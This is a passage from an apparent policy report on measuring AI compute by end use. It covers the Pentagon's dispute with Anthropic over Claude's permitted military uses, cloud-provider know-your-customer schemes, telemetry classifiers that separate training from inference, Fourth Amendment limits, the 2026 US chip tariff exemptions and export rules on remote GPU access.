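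Buying chips under Title III of the act would add far less. Dodge estimated that the several hundred million dollars in the act's fund could buy thousands of H100s, a tiny fraction of OpenAI's fleet.

A government with legal authority over commercial compute could not use all of it for secret work immediately. If a provider ran 1 million H100e, with 100,000 of them in sites approved for secret data, an order could cover the full million, but only the 100,000 could start on secret work right away. The rest could run unclassified jobs, such as planning supplies or forecasting weather. A useful emergency inventory would therefore have to list each site's security approval as well as its chips.

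It would also need to show who loses capacity. An order to SpaceX for Colossus 1 would take chips from Anthropic, whose own customers may include hospitals. Dodge cites a similar warning from federal auditors in 2022 that defence orders for scarce chips could come at the expense of companies that make lifesaving medical equipment. If the order took only the chips used for experiments, patients would not notice a difference, at least for a while.

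### The dispute over what Claude could be used for

A buyer and a supplier can disagree about purpose long after the buyer has gained access, as the Pentagon and Anthropic did in 2026. Anthropic was the first AI company to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified systems. The Pentagon then wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow two of them, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

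In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". When the company still refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products within six months, according to Engadget's *Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and NVIDIA will provide AI tech to Pentagon*. The Pentagon also raised the Defense Production Act in its ultimatum (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). In March, it instead used two procurement laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

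The two courts reached different results, largely because the laws define the risk differently. One law concerns an "adversary" that might compromise a national security system. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had misused this law. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge saw no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation".

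The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers manipulation or sabotage by "any person". On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under this law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority did not require hostile intent and concluded that the order was issued because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements about AI safety. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this law too.

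According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also asserted that a potential military operation would breach Claude's terms of use. The Pentagon argued that a refusal during an active operation could lead to deaths, and the court found this concern reasonable.

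Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief by seventeen former national security officials supporting Anthropic's request for a rehearing. They argued that the Pentagon had announced its decision before completing the required review. The appeals court had treated the procedural failings as harmless. The officials also warned that the ruling would discourage developers from setting safeguards.

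The case was still open in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The Pentagon can keep excluding Claude from its contracts until it or a court changes the order. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

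If a provider recorded all this work as "national security", translating documents and selecting targets without human approval would have the same label, although Anthropic accepted the first and refused the second. Limits also differ between suppliers. One of the companies in the May agreements secured a clause requiring human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, according to a person who described the contract to reporters. A more useful record would list the uses each contract permits and any the supplier has refused, although only the agency might know what its staff did.

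The dispute could also shift defence compute from one company to another without changing the number of chips used for defence. Amazon's announcement of new government capacity listed Claude among the models it would offer there. If the Pentagon moves its work to another company's model in the same Amazon region, an analyst who sorts compute by developer would have to attribute less national security compute to Anthropic.

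## What a cloud provider can learn about a customer's purpose

Armed forces publish little about their computing, but the cloud providers that serve them and other customers keep records. A provider knows whom it bills and can measure what its chips are doing. With enough access, it could also read the work itself. A customer's name often reveals more about its purpose than a month of chip measurements, so more intrusive evidence is not always more informative.

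### Bills and identity

To bill a customer, a provider has to know who is paying, which chips they used and for how long. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates such records as usable for oversight today, because providers already collect them to charge customers, detect fraud and run their services efficiently. Each provider's records cover only its own machines, so they omit any chips the customer rents elsewhere or owns.

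A cloud provider can often place a customer's use in a broad category from the customer's name alone. A bank's use is probably enterprise, and a defence ministry's is governmental. The name is not enough to classify doubtful cases, such as the ministry's payroll, the bank's public chatbot or a freelancer's personal account.

Billing data shows how much compute a customer used much better than it shows what the compute was for. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that a provider can convert chip-hours into total operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. At 40% of an H100's rated speed, a run of that size takes about 35 million chip-hours, or almost 49,000 H100s running for thirty days. A provider could spot such a customer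 from the invoice alone, but the invoice would not show whether the customer was training a model or serving one.

### The declared purpose

A provider can also ask the customer what the computing is for. Ansari includes the customer's stated purpose among the things that know-your-customer (KYC) checks would record, along with its identity, ultimate owners and key staff.

A customer's declaration can cover every distinction in the classification. The provider could ask who pays for the service, whether members of the public use it directly, and whether any of it supports a military or intelligence mission. An honest customer with a single product could answer in a few minutes.

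But the answers go out of date. After Anthropic started using Colossus 1, anyone relying on xAI's earlier description of it would have been wrong about both the model and its users. A company might sell its software to schools in January and to a police force in June. The provider would have to ask again when a contract came up for renewal or the customer's usage changed sharply.

Providers can check some declarations against outside records, such as bank licences, app store listings and the many defence contracts that are public. Customers also have a reason to be truthful, because they could lose access over a false statement in a contract. The providers' general rules are less helpful. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a Harvard Journal of Law & Technology study of US constitutional limits, describes Amazon's policy, which bans illegal and seriously harmful uses and lets Amazon investigate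 suspected violations. A customer can obey this policy without telling Amazon whether it serves civilians or the military.

### Readings from the chips

Telemetry is the stream of routine readings that chips produce while they work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) tested how much nine such readings reveal. The readings covered how busy the processor and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and how much data moved in and out of the chip. None contains any of the customer's code, data or model.

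The researchers took the readings once a second on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200 data-centre chip. They made 1,404 runs: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They then trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether a 30-second stretch of readings came from training. It was right 98.2% of the time.

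The method works because training involves extra computation, which affects power draw. To answer a request, a chip only has to run the model forwards. In training, it also works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass. Training therefore needs about three times as much computing per token as inference.

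Even with 98.2% accuracy, the classifier may raise many false alarms on a real cloud. It flagged 3.1% of the stretches of activity that were not training and missed 1.1% of those that were. If a tenth of a cloud's activity were training, then out of 1,000 stretches the classifier would flag about 99 of the 100 that were training and about 28 of the other 900, so more than a fifth of its flags would be wrong. Checking many stretches from the same job would probably remove most of these errors, unless the job consistently resembled training.

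These readings normally come from software on a machine that someone else controls. In September, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested a measurement that an outside auditor could make independently. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the signal 10 million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work covered 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier first separated AI from non-AI recordings, then separated AI training from inference. It classified 97% of the recordings correctly, even though the models in the test were not in its training data.

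This evidence is promising but narrow. The study used a single chip, and its largest model had 21 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to a frontier developer's cluster. An auditor would also need physical access to the machines and would probably have to stay on site continuously. In both studies, accuracy fell when users disguised their work.

Such methods can separate AI from other computing. At a national laboratory that runs both weapons simulations and language models on the same GPUs, they would show how much of the total compute is used for AI.

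Cloud providers can also separate training from inference, which helps estimate a developer's R&D compute but does not measure it directly. Suppose a developer uses 40 chip-hours for training, 20 for generating synthetic data and running its own coding agents, and 40 for serving customers. Telemetry would show 40% training and 60% inference. Counting all the inference as customer use would overstate customer use by half.

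### A hospital and an army can produce the same readings

All these classifiers identify the kind of computation, not its purpose. Suppose a hospital and an army each rent eight GPUs and run the same open-weight model, the hospital to summarise discharge notes and the army to summarise intercepted messages of similar length. The chips do much the same arithmetic, so their power draw, temperature and memory use can be the same. When these readings match, even a more accurate classifier could not use them to tell the two customers apart.

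More detailed readings would not solve the problem either. Rahman and Tajdari describe a system called WAVE, which used 24 finer measurements to distinguish kinds of inference with 87% to 93% accuracy, but taking those measurements added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. Even identifying the exact model would not distinguish the hospital from the army, because both would be running the same one.

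The timing of usage may hint at a customer's purpose. A service that is busiest in the evening probably has many consumers, while one that goes quiet at weekends probably serves offices. But schools and many soldiers also keep office hours, so the weekday pattern could come from education or the military as well as from business.

Telemetry is more useful for contradicting a customer's declared purpose than for confirming it. If a customer said it was only running a finished model for a tutoring app, but its chips spent a month training a model, the provider would have good reason to ask questions. If the chips were running inference, the readings would be consistent with the tutoring app, but also with nearly any other service.

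The table shows what a provider would need to classify five hypothetical customers.

| Customer renting the chips | Telemetry | Evidence of purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital summarising discharge notes | Inference | The customer's name |
| Army unit summarising intercepted messages | Inference | The contract or the content, because the name would also fit payroll work |
| Company with a tutoring app | Inference | The declared purpose |
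| Bank training a model to detect fraud | Training | The customer's name |
| AI developer that serves all four | Training and inference | The developer's own records |

### Reading the content

A provider that reads the content of requests can classify some uses that it could not classify from customer names and usage readings. For example, the same defence account might send one request to calculate sick pay and another to rank targets for a strike, and the provider could tell them apart from the text.

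How easily a provider could read that text depends on the service. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares customers who use a model hosted by the cloud provider with those who rent hardware and run a model themselves. For hosted models, an automated system could check requests and keep logs for inspection only when it found strong signs of a specific misuse, such as work on a pathogen. For rented hardware, monitoring content might require advances in confidential computing, which protects data in isolated hardware even while the chip processes it. Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring at the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable.

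Their proposal looks for rare and dangerous requests, so the system could discard almost everything it checked. Classifying traffic by end use would mean labelling all of it, or at least a random sample. Each label would be less sensitive than an accusation of misuse, but the labelling would involve far more people who had done nothing wrong.

Content can also be ambiguous. A request to fix a spreadsheet formula looks about the same whether it comes from a soldier, an accountant or a student. Training data can be just as unclear, since a model trained on satellite images might later count crops or tanks. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) states that providers cannot currently verify what kind of data a customer is training on unless they have direct access to the customer's code and data.

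### Providers as record-keepers and verifiers

The idea that cloud providers should check their customers on the public's behalf comes from banking, where KYC rules require banks to verify their clients. Microsoft had suggested something similar for AI before Egan and Heim worked out a scheme in 2023. They were mainly concerned about dangerous new models and about foreign militaries using restricted American chips remotely. In outline, their scheme, with some details as Ansari describes them, would work like this:

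1. The government sets a compute threshold and revises it as technology changes.
2. The provider verifies who the customer is, who owns it and what it says the computing is for.
3. The provider counts the customer's chip-hours, with warnings as the total approaches the threshold.
4. It keeps records, looks for signs of fraud and reports customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government.
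5. The government can require it to refuse or end a customer's access.

The last step is an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can switch off remote access at any time, while a government cannot recall an exported chip.

Heim and colleagues developed the idea in 2024, proposing that providers should help secure AI systems, keep records of large-scale use, verify what customers report and, in some cases, restrict access to enforce the rules. They compared these duties with those of airlines, which have to check passengers' identities, keep records and sometimes refuse boarding. To verify a developer's report of a training run, a provider might compare it with the computing the developer actually used. Companies that supply computing to their own AI laboratories would have the same duties, so Google could not avoid them by calling DeepMind an internal user.

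Neither proposal would classify most compute by end use, because both concentrate on frontier models. A hospital that ran 200 H100s all year would use about 1.75 million chip-hours, 5% of the 35 million in the earlier example, so it would never be asked about its purpose under a scheme with that threshold. Egan and Heim also largely left out inference, which is the computing that directly serves consumers, businesses and governments.

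*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains why extending the checks to inference would be harder. Large training runs come from a few identifiable customers who commit to long jobs, whereas inference arrives as a huge number of small requests, many generated by software. Checking each account once, and again when its use changed, would be more practical than checking each request. Providers would still have to check far more customers than under a frontier threshold, and Goemans and colleagues note that critics already consider KYC for cloud providers incompatible with privacy rules.

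### Where the KYC rules stand

The US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud providers in January 2024. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), providers would have to run a "Customer Identification Program" for foreign customers and report certain transactions in which foreign persons could train large AI models.

According to Lu, a report on a training run would contain the customer's name and address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. These details identify the customer but give little indication of whom the computing serves. The rule also concerns foreign customers, so it would not produce data on how American hospitals, banks and armed forces use the cloud.

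The proposal was meant to carry out two executive orders. The first Trump administration issued one in January 2021 that asked for identity checks. President Biden's 2023 order added the reports on AI training, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The revocation did not by itself cancel the 2021 order's instruction on identity checks, but the Commerce Department had apparently not finished the rule by May 2026. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed and not enacted. VOVE ID, a company that sells identity checks, also treats the final rule as unpublished in *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* and expects providers to have a year to comply after publication. It adds that US export licences for advanced chips already include KYC conditions, though its commercial interest is a reason for caution.

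The European and British measures that Ansari reviews focus instead on model developers. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, while the UK tests models by agreement with their developers. Both rely on developers to report their own compute figures, and neither has cloud providers record what their customers use inference for.

### When the customer has customers of its own

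Identity checks reveal most when the paying customer is also the user. If the customer rents the chips out to others, as Microsoft does with some of its capacity, the provider knows only the next company in the chain. The proposed US rule would partly address this by covering foreign resellers of American cloud services and, according to JD Supra's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*, US resellers too. Each company would then identify its own customers, and an official with access to all the records could trace the chips along the chain.

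A developer that sells access to a model is harder to fit into such a scheme. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer only a ready-made model from their definition of a compute provider. Suppose a student uses a tutoring app that runs on Claude, on chips that Anthropic rents from Amazon. Amazon knows Anthropic, Anthropic knows the tutoring company, and the tutoring company knows the student. A KYC check at Amazon would identify only Anthropic, which uses compute for research, consumers, businesses and government.

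By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 2.9 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, or 18% to 24% of the AI compute then running. They rented most of it. Even perfect identity checks on those rentals would identify only the two companies, not the end uses of the compute.

The cloud provider sometimes knows more than the developer does, because it has the billing details of customers who buy Claude through its service. A full list of Claude's business users would therefore require records from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic.

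One remedy would be for companies to pass information about purpose up the chain without naming users. The tutoring company would tell Anthropic that members of the public use its app. Anthropic would add the app's compute to its total for public-facing services, then report its totals to a regulator. This would make companies that build on other developers' models responsible for part of the count. Ansari cites research that calls such companies an essential part of governing AI, but recommends starting with voluntary guidance before regulating them directly. Small companies may not know exactly what their customers do, so the reports would need an "unknown" category.

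### Encryption, contracts and the Fourth Amendment

Even if a government required providers to inspect their customers' work to classify it better, they might be technically unable to do so. Lu explains that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer encryption and let customers keep their own keys. All three also offer confidential computing, which can hide a customer's data from the provider even while the chips are processing it. Hospitals and defence contractors have good reason to choose these options, so the most sensitive work may also be the hardest to classify from its content.

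Contracts limit access too. Amazon promises to use customer content only with consent and to disclose it only when the law or a binding government order requires it. Microsoft denies its staff access to customer data by default and promises not to build back doors for governments. Google's terms are less explicit. If a law required these companies to inspect their customers' models, they would have to break their promises or redesign their services.

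In the United States, customers could also object under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. It does not normally restrict private companies, but a company can become an agent of the government if it searches mainly to help the authorities. Courts use different tests to decide when that has happened. Lu thinks the rule proposed in 2024 would probably not have this effect, because it would require providers to report training they already know about without making them search for it. A law that made them search through training data would be much more vulnerable to this objection.

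The outcome would also depend on the kind of information. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the numbers a person dials have no Fourth Amendment protection, because the caller gives them to the telephone company. Lu argues that chip-hours and payment details are similar, because customers hand them over in the ordinary course of business. Encrypted content is closer to a locked container. In more recent cases about mobile phones, the Court has been more willing to protect digital records that reveal a great deal about a person.

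Courts have not settled whether people can expect privacy in encrypted cloud data. Legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create such an expectation, partly because decoding a message resembles translating it from a foreign language. Critics reply that anyone can learn a language, while a secret key is meant to keep others out. Courts also disagree about whether users give up protection by accepting a provider's terms. In one case about child abuse images, a court found that a user had consented to Microsoft's scan by accepting its terms. In another case, a federal appeals court found that an internet company's users kept their protection even though the company had reserved the right to look at their email.

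Telemetry probably gets less legal protection, since providers already monitor their machines to keep them running. This is less certain if a law orders a provider to build a new classifier and apply it to every customer, because the provider would struggle to show that it was acting for its own business reasons. Customers would then have to persuade a court that they could reasonably expect privacy in power and temperature readings. That would be difficult if the readings were infrequent and coarse, but more detailed ones could strengthen their case. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that used physical signals to recover a model's structure and even the text that users had written.

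The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. Lu expects courts to uphold a duty to report plain facts, such as a customer's name or the length of a training run. She is less sure they would uphold a duty to judge whether a model could serve a malicious purpose, because the provider would have to give an opinion. By the same reasoning, the government could probably require a provider to pass on a customer's declared category, but a rule that made the provider decide for itself whether an app was military would be easier to challenge. Lu also argues that forcing a company to write decryption software would be compelled speech, but other scholars disagree because they think purely functional code expresses nothing.

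### Reporting totals instead of reading everything

The simplest reply to these objections is to collect less. Lu recommends limiting reports to objective usage figures and transaction records, which providers already have. She accepts that the easiest figures to collect may have little to do with what matters to the regulator. Chip-hours and names would be enough to compile a table of large customers, but not to distinguish an army's payroll from its intelligence work.

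Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing could eventually let customers prove specific facts about a job without revealing the data behind it. Other proposals would put a meter on the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. A meter would give a trustworthy count of operations, but the count would not distinguish a hospital's use from an army's.

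A more useful way to identify purpose is for the developer's own software to sort conversations into work and private use, and for the developer to publish only the totals. Developers already process their users' text to answer it, except where a customer runs the model in its own protected environment. The software could label each conversation as the model handles it, without keeping the text or the user's name. Goemans and colleagues call for privacy-preserving ways to share statistics about how people use models, although mainly to help plan how society should adapt to AI.

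Totals can be fairly accurate even when many individual labels are wrong. Let *q* be the share of compute that the software labels as work, *s* the share of real work that it labels correctly, and *f* the share of private use that it wrongly labels as work. The true share of work is:

(*q* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

If the software labels 45% of the compute as work, but recognises only 90% of real work and mislabels 20% of private use as work, the true share of work is (45 − 20) ÷ (90 − 20), or about 36%. The developer could estimate the two error rates from a small sample of conversations that users had agreed to let reviewers read. This corrects the total but does not identify which conversations the software mislabelled, so a rule that restricted individual customers would need far better labels.

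An outside auditor would have to check the classifier, since a developer facing stricter rules for one category might want to underreport it. The auditor could test the classifier on invented conversations with known purposes, without seeing any real ones.

Publishing totals protects users' privacy well in a category with millions of users, such as consumer use. National security may have only a handful of customers on a given service, so a sudden rise in the total could reveal that one of them was preparing an operation. A defence agency could also refuse to let a developer's classifier run on its classified network. The developer might then be able to report only the capacity in the contract, and only the agency could tell how much of it went to payroll and how much to intelligence.

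## Laws that already sort computing by end use

Several laws already make a tax, a licence or a safety duty depend on what chips are used for, although cloud providers often cannot tell how their own chips are used. A US tariff, US export controls, the EU's AI Act and a British bill on data-centre security all distinguish between uses. Each needs rules for who declares the use, what counts as proof and what happens if the use changes.

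### The US chip tariff

On 14 January 2026, President Trump signed Proclamation 11002, which put a 25% duty on a narrow group of AI chips from the next day. The Federal Register published the text and annex as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). Trump acted under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Secretary had found that the United States consumes about a quarter of the world's chips but fully makes only about a tenth of those it needs.

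A chip's speed determines whether the duty can apply at all. The annex uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's rated operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. For the H100, that is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The duty covers chips in two bands:

- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second;
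- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia's H200 falls in the lower band because it has the H100's speed but faster memory. AMD's MI325X falls in the upper band. The H100 falls outside both bands because its memory is too slow, and the GB200 does because its TPP of about 40,000 is too high.

Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that importers paid almost none of the duty on the $143.2 billion of processing units that entered the country in the first half of 2026, and attributes this to the exemption for data centres. The chips' speed probably explains a good part of it, because a GB200 falls outside the duty's limits and would owe nothing even if its importer claimed no exempt use.

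### Seven exempt uses

For chips inside the bands, the duty depends on how the importer plans to use them. The annex lists seven exempt uses, each with its own tariff heading.

| Exempt use in the United States | Definition or examples in the annex | What the category describes |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | A facility that needs more than 100 MW of new load for AI | A place |
| Repairs and replacements | None | An activity |
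| Research and development | Any systematic study, or systematic work towards useful products, services or methods | An activity |
| Start-ups | "Emerging growth companies" under securities law | A kind of company |
| Consumer electronics outside data centres | Gaming, personal computers, workstations, cars | A purpose |
| Civil industrial uses outside data centres | Factory robots, industrial machinery | A purpose |
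| Public sector | None | A kind of user |

The Commerce Secretary can exempt other uses that strengthen the US technology supply chain. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, noted that the proclamation gave no details of how this would work.

The categories overlap because they describe different things. A young AI developer that imports H200s for a 150 MW site, to train a model for a federal agency, could plausibly claim the data centre, research, start-up and public sector exemptions. Even if the customs service published the value of imports under each heading, the totals would partly reflect which exemption importers found easiest to claim. The public sector category also includes both the tax office and the armed forces.

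The data-centre category does not depend on whom the computing serves. Its definition lists inference, training, simulation and synthetic data, and a chip used for any of these qualifies. H200s for a large enough site enter free of the duty whether they will run GenAI.mil, help a bank's programmers or recommend videos to teenagers. If xAI had imported the chips for Colossus 1 under this rule, the later switch from Grok to Claude would not have changed their tariff heading.

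The size of the site affects whether chips qualify for the data-centre exemption. If an H200 needs as much power as an H100, a load of 100 MW supports up to about 69,000 of them. A hospital company that wanted 200 H200s for its own machine room could not use the exemption, but the same chips would qualify if it rented them for the same end use from a cloud provider with a large new site.

The hospital could also argue that a small machine room is not a "data center" under the annex's definition, and then claim the exemption for civil industrial uses outside data centres. It is unclear whether running a hospital counts as "industrial". Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), another law firm, warned that the consumer and industrial exemptions were so broad that many uses could arguably qualify.

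### A declaration at the border

The importer or its customs broker declares the use by choosing a heading on the import form. Joffroy's *The Same Chip, 25 Percent or Zero*, a customs broker's guide, gives the example of a $100,000 shipment of covered chips. The importer pays either $25,000 or nothing, depending on the declared use.

The rules for proving end use are the least developed part of the system. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026) lists the tariff heading for each use but does not mention a certificate or a later inspection. The proclamation left the Commerce Department to decide whether to require end-use certificates and to publish any requirement. Troutman Pepper Locke expected importers to need them, and EY (2026) advised companies to watch for a notice.

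Customs law has stricter models. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* points to exemptions for farm machinery, which require importers to keep and submit documents showing the actual use. Officials could presumably demand similar evidence for chips. Delivery records and a power contract would largely show that the chips had reached a 100 MW site, but proving a "civil industrial" use might take much more evidence.

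The proclamation has no clause on later changes in use. An importer that lies at the border risks penalties under general customs law, but a company that honestly imported chips for research and used them a year later to run a commercial service has not obviously lied. A start-up could also outgrow the legal definition of one while its chips were still running.

### What the tariff is for

The light checks make more sense given the duty's main target, which White & Case describes as chips not meant for use in the United States. In the same week, the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), opened a route for selling H200-class chips to China, provided they are first tested in the United States. The law firm Wilson Sonsini sees the duty as a way for the government to take a share of the revenue from those sales.

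A chip that enters the United States only for testing doesn't qualify for the exemptions for US uses, so its importer pays the 25% duty. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual Track Approach*, the importer can't reclaim the duty when the chip leaves for China, because the proclamation rules out the usual refund on re-exported goods. To collect this duty, the government mainly has to know whether a chip is staying in the country, which is much easier to establish than whether it will serve a bank or a consumer.

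### A review without a published result

The proclamation required the Commerce Secretary to report by 1 July 2026 on the market for data-centre chips, so that the president could decide whether to change the duty. As of 27 August, the department had not published the report and the exemption remained in place, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026).

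Stan also cites an estimate by the Computer and Communications Industry Association that removing the data-centre exemption would cost the US economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. The association represents large technology companies that buy these chips, so it has an interest in a high figure. It presumably assumed a much wider duty than the current one, since removing the exemption without widening the performance bands would leave the GB200 untaxed.

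Mint's *Trump administration weighs semiconductor tariffs; tech industry warns of AI setback*, which summarises reporting by Politico, describes a proposal for a wider duty that would cover laptops, game consoles and data-centre servers as well as chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured linking relief for foreign companies to their investment in US chip factories, so relief would depend less on how the chip is used. Technology companies were lobbying instead for exemptions like those of January.

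As of 26 November, the US government had not published broader chip tariffs, according to Taiwan's cabinet (UDN, *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*). Separate tariffs that the administration proposed that week under a different law exclude chips and servers (Mint, *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*). The January exemptions therefore appear unchanged.

### Military end use and sales to China

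US export controls have included end-use tests for much longer. Under the military end-use rules, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that certain goods will support weapons or other military equipment in China or several other countries. It also needs one if the buyer is a "military end user", which includes the armed forces and companies that support military work. A related rule for military intelligence covers a much wider range of goods.

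The two tests can classify the same computing differently. A Chinese army unit buying a server for payroll would still be a military end user, even though US law excludes payroll from its definition of a national security system. The test based on the user is broader, but an exporter can apply it without knowing what the buyer will compute.

Other controls use the type of machine as a proxy for its purpose. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised restrictions on supplying Chinese supercomputers, with the stated aim of slowing China's military modernisation. These restrictions treat use in a supercomputer as the end use, whether the machine models weapons or the weather.

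In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the agency treats H200-class chips bound for China. BIS had presumed that it would refuse a licence, but it now considers each application on its merits. The conditions in the Federal Register include the following:

- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half of the shipments of that chip for use in the United States.
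- Making chips for China must not take factory capacity away from chips for US customers.
- The sale must not breach the existing end-use and end-user controls.
- The buyer has to screen its own customers, to stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

The exporter makes most of these commitments before the chips leave. According to Wilson Sonsini, the exporter also has to supply certifications about the end use and end users. Under the cap, a manufacturer that has shipped 400,000 chips for US use can send at most 200,000 to China. It therefore has to count its sales by end use, though here end use means only the country where the chips will run.

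After delivery, much depends on the buyer's own know-your-customer checks. These might catch a company on a US blacklist but would be less likely to catch an army unit that rents chips through an ordinary software firm.

### Following the chip after export

For years, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could rent them in a third country. BIS had advised that supplying computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. In November 2026, BIS changed its position with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

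A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. The threshold equals 758 H100s or about 300 GB200s. Capacity in linked data centres counts together, so a provider can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's chips between two sites.

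The threshold appears to measure capacity rather than use over time. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s for a year would stay below it despite using 6.1 million chip-hours, while one that rented 1,000 for a week would exceed it despite using 168,000.

The rule covers restricted companies' own contracts and those of customers that train or supply models for them, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a developer in Singapore rented 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese firm, the data centre providing the chips would fall under the rule even though its direct customer was not Chinese.

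Exporters have to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, that is a red flag the exporter must resolve before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten goes further, advising that the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use in that case.

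The rule differs most from the tariff in what happens after delivery. If a foreign data centre later starts serving restricted companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs authorisation from BIS, even though the chips have not moved. Exporters that ship without a licence must warn recipients of this requirement. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

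### The exemption for recommender systems

The nationality of the final customer's parent company decides most cases under the November rule. A provider needs the same kind of authorisation to serve a Chinese-owned shop that runs a chatbot for European customers as it would to serve a Chinese weapons maker. BIS can consider the difference between the two uses only when it reviews the licence application.

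Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social networks, are the exception. BIS exempts them because it thinks they pose less of a threat to national security. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) describes recommender systems as suggesting products or content based on information such as past purchases and searches. Anyone relying on the exemption has to report it to BIS.

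Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that the exemption covers only systems used exclusively for recommendations and excludes any system that generates new content or includes a model capable of doing so. A Chinese-owned video app could therefore rent 5,000 chips abroad to rank clips without its provider needing a licence. If the app built its ranking on a language model that could also write captions, the exemption would not apply.

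That boundary may be hard to maintain. Chinese companies have the same reasons as Google to build language models into their advertising and recommendations. Officials would also have trouble checking from outside whether a claim of exclusive use is true, since telemetry might not distinguish a chatbot's training run from a large recommender's.

### Approved operators and high-risk destinations

The November rule also ended the "Data Center Validated End User" programme, which approved particular data-centre operators to receive advanced chips. The programme ended together with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing framework from January 2025 that BIS had never enforced. An older, similar programme that is not specific to data centres remains.

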